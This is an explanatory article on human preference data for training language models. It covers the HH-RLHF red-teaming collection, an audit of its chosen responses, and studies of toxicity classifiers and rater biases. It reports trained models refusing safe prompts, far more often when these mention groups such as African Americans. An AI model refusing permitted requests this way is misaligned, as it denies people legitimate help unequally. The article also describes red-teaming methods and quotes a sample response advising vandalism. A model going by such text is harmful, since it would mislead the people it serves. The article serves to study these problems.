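# Toxicity and bias in human feedback data for language models, and the missing measure of its quality

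## What is human feedback data, and how does a model learn from it?

Human feedback data is a record of people's judgements about text, most of it written by language models. A language model is first trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word. This differs from answering a question well, and a model with only this training will ignore instructions, make up facts and sometimes produce abuse. Developers reduce these problems by showing people two or more responses to the same request, asking which they prefer, and training the model to write more of the preferred kind. The people who make these comparisons are called raters, and they may be paid workers or ordinary users of a chatbot.

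A language model can depend on ratings from only a few people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a workforce of about 40 contractors. Datasets of this kind contain hateful, sexual and dangerous text, some of it included on purpose. Their labels sometimes favour that text, and they reflect the habits and mistakes of the people who made them. There is no accepted measure of the quality of such datasets.

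### One preference pair

Human feedback data consists of preference pairs. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), each pair contains at least a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response. Datasets differ in almost everything else.

In an invented example, the prompt is "My landlord won't return my deposit. Write him a text message." A language model picks each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce quite different responses. Response A is "Mr Cole, my tenancy ended on 3 May and I have not had my deposit back. Please return it by Friday or I will open a dispute." Response B is "You're a thieving parasite. Pay up or the whole street will hear what you are." The rater reads both and clicks on A, which makes A the chosen response and B the rejected response. The pair goes into a file with thousands of others.

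The label doesn't record the rater's reason, which may have been the courtesy, the deadline, or just A's greater length. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that every response on offer may be wrong. Some collection tools record how strongly the rater felt. Anthropic's did, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences, and gave the rest equal weight.

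This record consists of a prompt, the responses to it, and the choice between them. Any of the three can introduce a flaw.

The prompts determine which subjects the data covers, and a model learns little about situations they leave out. Customers trying out OpenAI's models supplied most of the InstructGPT prompts, and over 96% of that dataset was in English. Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, and in one part of the project their task was to provoke the model into harmful replies, which is called red-teaming. Hostile prompts tend to bring hostile text into the data.

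The responses a rater is shown limit which preferences they can express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model only produces secular replies, their choices can't reveal this difference. To see how common this is, the researchers sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained even one response leaning towards traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised that to 60%.

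They then trained models on both kinds of data. Fine-tuning on ordinary samples barely moved a model towards the target values, but a model tuned on the deliberately varied responses beat the original in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o, a language model, both labelled the data and judged the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the responses but does not show that human raters would be more satisfied. Still, even careful labelling cannot capture a preference if the responses give raters no way to express it.

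The choice depends on both the rater and the instructions. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They said that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work.

### From choices to scores

To learn from these choices, a developer usually trains a reward model: a model that reads a prompt and a response and gives back a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

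P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1.

Suppose 100 raters saw the landlord pair and 60 chose A. The odds in favor of A are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap in scores that reproduces them is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Adding ten to both scores leaves the gap and the predicted odds unchanged, so a 60/40 split produces the same 0.41 whether both messages are excellent or both are vile.

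Training finds the scores by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For one pair it is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The reward model's loss is the average of this over the dataset. For the 60/40 pair, equal scores give an average loss of 0.693, and a gap of 0.41 gives the minimum, 0.673. A gap of 2 would predict that about 88 of the 100 raters choose A, but only 60 did, so the loss rises to 0.927. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's predictions match the split in the labels, whatever produced that split.

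In practice, most pairs have only one rater, so nobody sees a 60/40 split for them. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists one rater per prompt for both Anthropic's data and PRISM, a later collection from Oxford. The reward model has to estimate how divided people would be on a pair from single choices on similar pairs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the language model. Ouyang and colleagues first had raters write model answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking, and the researchers trained a reward model on those pairs. In the last step, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the responses, and training made high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty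 keeps the model close to its starting point. Training maximises the score minus β times the log of the ratio between the new model's probability of writing the response and the starting model's, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift into kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably. Raters never see most of the responses this stage reinforces, so anything the reward model learned from their labels, including errors, also affects training on prompts they never read.

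Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the RLHF objective and derives the ideal model for any given reward. Rearranging that equation gives the reward in terms of the model. The reward is β times the log of how much more likely the response is under the new model than under the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The DPO loss is therefore the loss above with β times the log ratio in place of r. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is largest when the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. The reward model's loss behaves the same way. This is efficient when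 the label is right, but it also means that a wrong label has a large effect when the model had the order right.

Developers usually check how good a reward model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally valid answers. Outside that last area, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the right one highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best system listed in the paper averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instruction following. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests its judges on 1,263 of the prompts, after leaving out the questions with several valid answers and setting aside 500 others to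 develop its method.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model could give much worse results, whatever its ranking, if it was built on a different model family from the model being trained. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls this sort of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The benchmark also doesn't directly measure the preference data, because it tests the finished reward model, whose score also depends on the choice of base model and the training settings.

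### The main datasets

Most published research on feedback quality uses a few public datasets. These datasets differ enough that a finding about one may not hold for another.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who labelled | Instruction to raters | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers, in conversation with a model | The same crowdworkers | Choose the more helpful and honest response; when red-teaming, the more harmful one | 169,352 comparisons |
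| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users, in their posts | Other Reddit users, by voting | None; they voted on comments as usual | Larger than the earliest sets, which had 16,000 to 64,000 pairs |
| LMArena (earlier Chatbot Arena, from LMSYS) | Visitors to a public website | The same visitors | Say which of two models answered better, or call a tie | Between 30,000 and 200,000 examples in the release that Shen and colleagues tested |
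| PRISM | 1,500 participants born in 75 countries | The same participants | Place each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 scored responses |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (Peking University) | Mostly language models | A team of about 28 people, together with AI | Judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately; in another part, make one overall choice | 44,600 prompts, 166,800 preferences |
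| Community Alignment (Meta) | Partly the researchers, partly the raters | 3,603 raters in five countries | Choose the best of four responses | 233,319 comparisons |
| UltraFeedback (AI-labelled) | Existing collections of instructions | A language model, no human raters | None; the labelling model scores each response | Between 30,000 and 200,000 examples in the version that Shen and colleagues tested |

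Reported sizes can differ for datasets of the same name, so two papers that name the same dataset may not have trained on the same rows. The figure of 169,352 for HH-RLHF is Zhang and colleagues' count, but the batches that Bai and colleagues list add up to about 162,000 comparisons (118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 from red-teaming). *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports 166,800 preferences for its dataset, while *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) gives exactly half that number, 83,400, for a dataset of the same name.

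"Preference" also means different things across these datasets. A Reddit vote is a public reaction, made without instructions, to a comment that a person wrote. A PRISM score comes from someone who chose the topic, often a contentious one, and Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. The machine-written prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF target 19 categories of harm. Once the files are reduced to chosen and rejected responses, a training program processes them all the same way.

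### Four faults that people run together

People use "toxic" and "biased" loosely for at least four separate problems in this data. The landlord pair can illustrate each one.

One is toxic text in the data, such as Response B, which is abusive and stays in the dataset whatever the rater decides. If the rater rejects it, it is a useful example of what to avoid, so counting insults cannot show whether a dataset teaches a model to insult people.

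But when a label rewards toxic text, training makes that text more likely. For example, a rater who has just lost a deposit of their own might choose B with some satisfaction. The same thing can happen without bad judgement. Anthropic's red-teaming raters were following instructions when they picked the more harmful response, so anyone using their choices to train a polite assistant must first reverse the labels.

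Systematic label bias occurs when labels consistently favor or disfavor responses with some feature. If raters always pick the longer message, for example, the model learns to ramble, even if nothing in the data is offensive. Lambert's chapter lists flattery, verbosity, formatting and the opening words of a response among the features that sway choices. Random label noise, such as accidental clicks spread evenly over the data, makes the signal weaker but doesn't teach the model a particular habit.

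Social bias is unequal treatment or portrayal of groups of people. Suppose the model drafts a polite reminder when the landlord is named Mr Cole and a threat to call the police when he is named Mr Okafor. A rater who sees only one of the two prompts may find nothing wrong with the response. The bias is visible only when someone compares responses to different prompts, but a single preference pair contains responses to just one prompt.

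Results from trained models suggest that toxicity and social bias do not rise and fall together, so a developer who reports lower toxicity has not shown anything about social bias. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, when told to be respectful, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but showed no significant improvement on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for stereotyped associations. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made their models' language more positive about every racial and religious group they tested but did not remove the bias.

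### How much human data do the laboratories still use?

Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models, which Lambert, writing in 2026, describes as "unknown". He says professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, and he puts a small contract for human preference data at about $500,000. To avoid this expense, many newer teams skip human collection and use AI feedback, meaning labels from a language model.

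Lambert writes in his chapter that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. In his lecture he says "very few" do, and names the HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker Nvidia as the best examples. There is nevertheless a large market for human comparisons. Arena, the company that grew out of LMArena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of launching a testing service for businesses. But that revenue comes from evaluating models, so it is little guide to what goes into training them.

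Researchers therefore study the data available to them, much of which is old. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still trains on HH-RLHF, four years after Anthropic described it, along with a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the private datasets share the flaws of these public ones. The laboratories seldom publish the instructions they give to raters, and without those and the labels, nobody else can check whether a model's behaviour reflects what the raters were told to reward.

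## How does toxic text get into preference data, and what does a model learn from it?

Much of the toxic text in safety datasets is there on purpose, unlike the abuse that web scrapes pick up by accident. Dataset makers ask people to provoke a model into harmful responses so that models can be trained to avoid them. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained only on helpfulness data was far easier to provoke, and that a reward model trained mainly to recognise helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising harmlessness. This makes sense, because a detailed plan for a bank robbery is helpful to someone who asks for one. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, also describes the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data as significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness data alone.

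Toxic examples only help if the labels point away from them and towards something better. Anthropic's HH-RLHF shows how hard that is to arrange.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

Raters talked to a model through a chat window. After each message they saw two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from the response they chose. They chose the better response when the task was helpfulness and the worse one when it was red-teaming.

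Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe their red-teaming instructions in detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Each rater first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then had about four turns, on a single topic, to get the model "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At the end, the rater scored the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers asked raters to be creative and avoid obvious profanity. They also warned raters about upsetting content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. In surveys, raters said they enjoyed the work.

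Asking raters to choose the worse of two responses had two advantages. Showing two responses per turn doubled a rater's chances of catching the model misbehaving, and each choice produced a pair for training a reward model. Anthropic then reversed the labels, so the response the rater had not chosen became the preferred, "harmless" one.

But this choice also made the conversations more harmful as they went on. By the third turn, both responses followed from a reply that the rater had already picked for being harmful. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this was good for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and they advised other teams to let conversations move in the better direction instead. In early trials, however, raters who had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful response sometimes got confused and made errors.

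Neither paper defines harm. Ganguli and colleagues considered the concept too complex and subjective. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method rather than prescribe values, and they hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more careful checks. They selected raters by spot-checking their writing, because they expected people who hold interesting conversations to judge responses well too. In a later comparison of labels on about 320 examples, researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%.

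The data also depends on which model wrote the responses. About 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons came from the project's first model, which had learned to imitate well-behaved conversations but had no training on human feedback. Another 2,000 came from a system that generated several responses and kept the best. The later RLHF models, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly, supplied 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none for red-teaming. The helpfulness data therefore improved as the models did, while the red-teaming data mostly shows how one early model behaved under attack.

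### When both responses are bad

Suppose a red-teaming rater asks, "How do I get back at my landlord?" Response A is "Pour paint over his car." Response B is "Set fire to his car." The rater correctly marks B as more harmful, and when the labels are reversed, A enters the dataset as the chosen response. Nobody has made a mistake, but the dataset now contains advice to commit vandalism where a reader would expect a good answer.

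A comparison records only which of two responses a rater preferred, so it can't show that both are bad. An option to say so would help, but Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), who reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, noted that most comparison tasks give raters no way to say that neither response is good. They thought this might be a particular problem for judging harm. Letting raters declare a tie doesn't solve the problem, because two excellent responses can also tie.

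The damage depends on what else is in the data. If another pair shows a polite refusal beating the paint advice, the reward model can learn to rank the refusal first, the paint advice second and arson last. Pairs of bad responses still contain information about which response is less harmful, and there is evidence that Anthropic's reward model learned from it. Bai and colleagues ran the model on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a separate collection of conversations in which people had marked harmful replies, and it gave those replies significantly lower scores.

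If the data contains few good responses to hostile requests, the reward model has little basis for telling a thoughtful response from a curt one. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem at an earlier stage of their project, when many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that "I can't answer that" probably earned a very good score on red-teaming prompts and was easy to learn. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it, but their data contained no examples of this beyond the first turn. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

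Ganguli and colleagues saw a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. One of their systems generated 16 responses, ranked them with the reward model and showed the rater the two it scored as least harmful. At every size they tested, this system was the hardest to draw harmful responses from, but it tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers.

### What the chosen responses contain

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked what raters had preferred. They knew of no earlier outside audit of a preference dataset, although researchers had already used this one to train more than 200 models.

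A clustering algorithm sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten groups by topic: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and irrelevant prompts. One rater, asked to attack the model, asked what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Others asked about bestiality and violent crime. The dataset has no label for severity, so all of these prompts count equally in training.

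The researchers assessed the responses by first reading 400 conversations to draw up categories, then labelling a random sample of 4,200 from the roughly 42,000 that raters had implicitly marked as the more harmless option. They checked only whether the model had declined the hostile request or explained what was wrong with it, and did not question each rater's idea of harm.

- **Acceptable, 11.8%.** The model refused for reasons of safety, or explained the harm and gave advice.
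- **Unhelpful, 44.5%.** The conversation was harmless only because the model failed: it produced strings of symbols, repeated the question, did not understand, or asked for more information.
- **Harmful, 43.7%.** The model answered the hostile request or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups, and the rejected response was worse.

So only about 500 of the 4,200 showed the behaviour a developer would want to teach. The raters may still have picked the better answer, since most people would prefer a string of punctuation to a racist joke. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because the dataset appears to show people picking good answers when over 40% of these conversations had no good answer to pick.

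A random sample of 4,200 has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points at most, so chance matters little. The judgements are less certain, because the paper's authors did all the labelling, they knew what they were looking for, and each conversation received only one label. The boundaries between the categories are also debatable. Asking for more information can be a sensible response to a strange request, and an ordinary answer to the alphabet soup question doesn't fit well into any of the three categories. A second team might move several percentage points between categories, but it would have to disagree very often to make acceptable responses the majority.

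These percentages describe HH-RLHF alone, and don't carry over to datasets whose raters had other instructions, such as PKU-SafeRLHF.

### What models learned from the dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on HH-RLHF. They chose these older models because none had undergone extensive safety training, so any new caution would have to come from the data. They trained three versions of each model, one on only the helpfulness data, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that left out every sample whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim", "young" or "American".

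Training followed the published DPO recipe. The model imitated the chosen responses for one pass through the data, then learned from the comparisons for two more. The imitation step makes the quality of the chosen responses especially important because it trains the model to reproduce the paint advice, whereas a comparison at least contrasts that advice with something worse.

The researchers tested the models on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Some of the prompts are unsafe, and a model should refuse them. Others, such as a question about killing a computer process, are safe, but a model that reacts to keywords may treat them as dangerous. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and the table gives the share of answers that counted as refusals.

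| Base model | Helpful only: safe prompts | Helpful only: unsafe prompts | Full data: safe prompts | Full data: unsafe prompts | Filtered: safe prompts | Filtered: unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 1.4% | 16.0% | 44.2% | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 1.0% | 26.0% | 62.5% | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The red-teaming data clearly had an effect, since models trained without it almost never refused anything. Models trained on the full dataset refused unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, by 27 to 37 percentage points, so their refusals were not random. But they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts.

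Some of these refusals look like copies of failed responses in the data. The full-data GPT-2 produced replies such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking", and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% for the helpful-only version. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that the model learned this from the many chosen responses in which Anthropic's early model had failed to answer.

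### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

Identity terms are unevenly spread across HH-RLHF. "Old", "young" and "American" are overrepresented in the helpfulness half, where people talk about cooking, history and holidays. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming half, among slurs and questions about crime. The chosen response in that half is often a refusal or a failure to answer. A model trained on both halves can improve its predictions by associating words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" with refusal, even though no rater expressed a preference for refusing because of those words.

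To test for this, the researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into each of the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, for 2,500 variations. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe variations that mentioned "African American" and 88% for "Hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Only the term changes between variations of a prompt, so the rest of the wording can't explain the gap. These prompts were all about discrimination, though, and the model might refuse a question about African American novelists less often.

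If the association comes from prompts that contain identity terms, removing those prompts should weaken it. Filtering them out did reduce refusals of safe prompts for almost every term. On XSTest, filtering made GPT-2 refuse fewer safe prompts, but its refusals of unsafe prompts fell by slightly more points. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose a little. Removing samples also changes the amount and mix of the data, so these results support the explanation but don't rule out other causes. The researchers say the filtered version is not meant as an improved dataset.

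The method of counting refusals adds more uncertainty, because a program simply searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I am a computer program". It would miss refusals worded differently and count answers that apologized but then gave full instructions. It also can't distinguish principled refusals from confusion, and many of the chosen responses were confused, so some of the apparent safety in the table may be incompetence.

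The models are also small and old, and larger ones with better data may behave quite differently. Bai and colleagues saw over-refusal in their own much larger models too, but this experiment shows the gap between groups only in small ones. The 92% figure also doesn't measure how often a current chatbot refuses.

Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unavoidable, because nobody can give a would-be murderer useful instructions and also be harmless. But refusing a safe question because it mentions an ethnic group protects no one. Researchers often describe such over-refusal as a necessary consequence of safety. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing Anthropic's work, and half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or a similar drawback. Bai and colleagues had traced part of the tension to how they collected their data, but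 according to the survey, later papers tended to leave this out and treat the trade-off as inevitable.

### Can software find the toxic text instead?

Reading 4,200 conversations is slow, and the whole dataset is many times larger. Most researchers who want to measure toxicity at scale use a classifier, a program trained on comments that people have labelled. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. It scores a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the API, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

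A score of 0.7 estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, not how severe it is or how many people would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments in which exactly half were toxic, and real data seldom looks like that. If the scores were perfectly accurate on that set, 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 would be toxic. The same score would mean a probability of about 11% in a collection where 5% of texts are toxic, and about 90% in one where 80% are. HH-RLHF contains both recipes and slurs, so a single cut-off would work very differently in its two halves. Many researchers use 0.7 or some other cut-off without reporting why.

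Perspective also scores a text without its context. If a user asks whether some ethnic group is inferior, the reply "Yes, definitely" contains no offensive words and may score better than a good response that names the group and condemns the insult. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which the classifier labelled replies to hate speech as hateful and missed hatred that relied on background knowledge. Long conversations are also a problem because the classifier scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from the published documentation.

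Perspective's errors fall unevenly on different groups. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English, reclaimed slurs, and content by and about LGBT people, while it missed much of the hatred aimed at marginalised groups. The errors also vary by language. One abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training comments or how, so outsiders can measure these gaps but can't trace them to the raters, the instructions or the texts.

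This makes the classifier a poor check on the fault that Chehbouni and colleagues found, since both the classifier and a model trained on HH-RLHF can associate a group's name with harm. If a developer used Perspective both to screen preference data and to grade the finished model, the results would look good partly because the same errors affected both steps. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity throughout language model development, where researchers have used Perspective to filter training text, produce toxicity labels, and score the resulting systems. They argue from published studies and ran no new experiment to measure how much the errors grow from one step to the next.

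Results from different years may not be comparable either. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When another team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell by 49%, although the text was unchanged. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark.

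Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun an old measurement, so Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference.

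Several replacements are available, each with drawbacks:

- **Detoxify** is open and the most widely used alternative. Its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They warn that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone or intent, and that it may be biased towards vulnerable minorities.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. Users call it by a name that stays the same even if OpenAI changes the model behind it, which could repeat the problem of silent retraining.
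- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are models that anyone can download and keep. The user writes the definition of harm into the prompt. This allows for more context, but two teams with different prompts are measuring different things.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures and where that measure stops applying. They recommend human labels where possible, or a downloadable classifier with a recorded version and calibrated scores. They caution against assuming that Perspective was worse than its rivals. Outsiders could find Perspective's faults because Jigsaw published its documentation and its own bias tests, but they have no comparable evidence about the closed alternatives.

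## Which traits do raters' choices reward?

A toxicity classifier measures one trait, which its makers chose in advance. Raters also respond to many other traits, such as tone, layout and confidence. Most researchers who study these influences start with a trait they suspect matters, such as length or flattery, and check whether the responses raters chose have more of it. This method can only detect traits that someone already suspects. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies traits from the data and then tests which ones raters favour.

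### Finding the traits in the data

Their method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one response's list from the other's captures how the two differ. For the landlord pair, the result would reflect that one message is courteous and the other abusive, but nobody could tell this by looking at the numbers.

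To make the record readable, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each dataset, without using the labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts its input into a few intermediate values and is trained to rebuild the input from them. Each one here has 32 of these values, called features, and sets all but about four to zero for a typical pair. With so few nonzero values, it can rebuild the input well only if each feature stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response refusing and the other complying. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of the trait and negative when response B does.

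The features don't come with names, so GPT-5 read five pairs on which a feature had a high value and described the difference in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then marked which response in each of 300 other pairs fitted the phrase better. The researchers kept a feature only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values, and about 20 of the 32 passed on average.

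Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to raters' choices:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

The researchers include word count because raters in many datasets favour longer responses, and the effect of length would otherwise be attributed to traits that tend to accompany it. To make β easier to interpret, they convert it into a change in win rate. This is the predicted chance that a response wins when it has the trait, minus its chance when the other response has it, at equal length. If nothing else favours either response, a change of −31 points means the response with the trait wins about 35% of the time and the other about 65%.

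The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness may largely determine which answer raters choose, and embeddings probably don't capture it. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether raters reward accuracy.

They also checked how much of raters' behaviour the features explain, compared with a reward model trained on the same labels. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the features miss most of what a reward model learns from Anthropic's data. Some raters in Community Alignment had written down their reasons, which the method never used. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair of responses, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

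### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, which are traits that differ between a dataset's paired responses, from expressed preferences, which are traits that also predict which response raters chose. A developer can list the measurable preferences before paying for any labels.

PRISM and Community Alignment show that the traits raters reward depend on the responses they are given. Both projects gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages at all with subjects such as abortion. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or stress social justice. No feature in Community Alignment concerns refusal,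 so its labels can't show whether those raters would have punished refusals.

### Opposite preferences

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, including the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives some of the larger effects, in percentage points of win rate, from the full lists in the paper's first version (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

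| Dataset | Traits that win | Traits that lose |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14); direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44); neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14); asserting definite opinions (−8) |
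| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit (Stanford Human Preferences) | Long explanations or personal anecdotes (+29); slang and informality (+7) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |
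| PKU-SafeRLHF | Long, reflective essays (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34); brief replies without explanation (−28) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal responses (−34) |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so these features can't be compared directly. To test the same trait in every dataset, the researchers had a language model read 10,000 random pairs of responses from each and mark which response showed more of the trait. They gave detailed results for five of the datasets, and raters in all five tended to favour direct, specific answers.

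The datasets conflict on many other traits, usually with Reddit and LMArena on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favour an informal tone, while PRISM raters dislike it more than any other trait tested. Reddit users favour a critical stance that emphasises harms, and Community Alignment raters disfavour it.

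How the data was collected probably explains much of this. Reddit users vote on public comments, where a good joke may be the best contribution, whereas PRISM steered people towards religion and politics. In HH-RLHF, the aversion to harmful answers partly reflects Anthropic's decision to reverse the red-teaming labels. Each group's choices make sense in its own setting, but developers often combine several feedback datasets in training. A joke then counts in a response's favour in some comparisons and against it in others, and standard RLHF doesn't represent the disagreement. The preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways.

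### Why correlation is enough

The regression finds traits that correlate with winning, but Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure any of these traits causes raters to choose a response. A reward model has the same limitation, because it learns whatever predicts the label, whether or not it influenced the raters.

The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably comes from raters rejecting irrelevant answers. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to reduce waste. Another asked how to build a website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to mark down sustainability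 in general, including for a user who asks how to cut a factory's emissions.

A similar risk with HH-RLHF is that a reward model could learn that expressing uncertainty is always bad. Its raters tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification, perhaps because Anthropic's early models often did so when they could have given a useful answer.

### Are LMArena users voting for toxic responses?

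Refusal has the largest effect on raters' choices in the LMArena dataset. Movva and colleagues also found a 14-point penalty for responses that avoid sexual description or roleplay. They consider three of the dataset's five strongest preferences potentially unsafe and conclude that many of its labels are misaligned.

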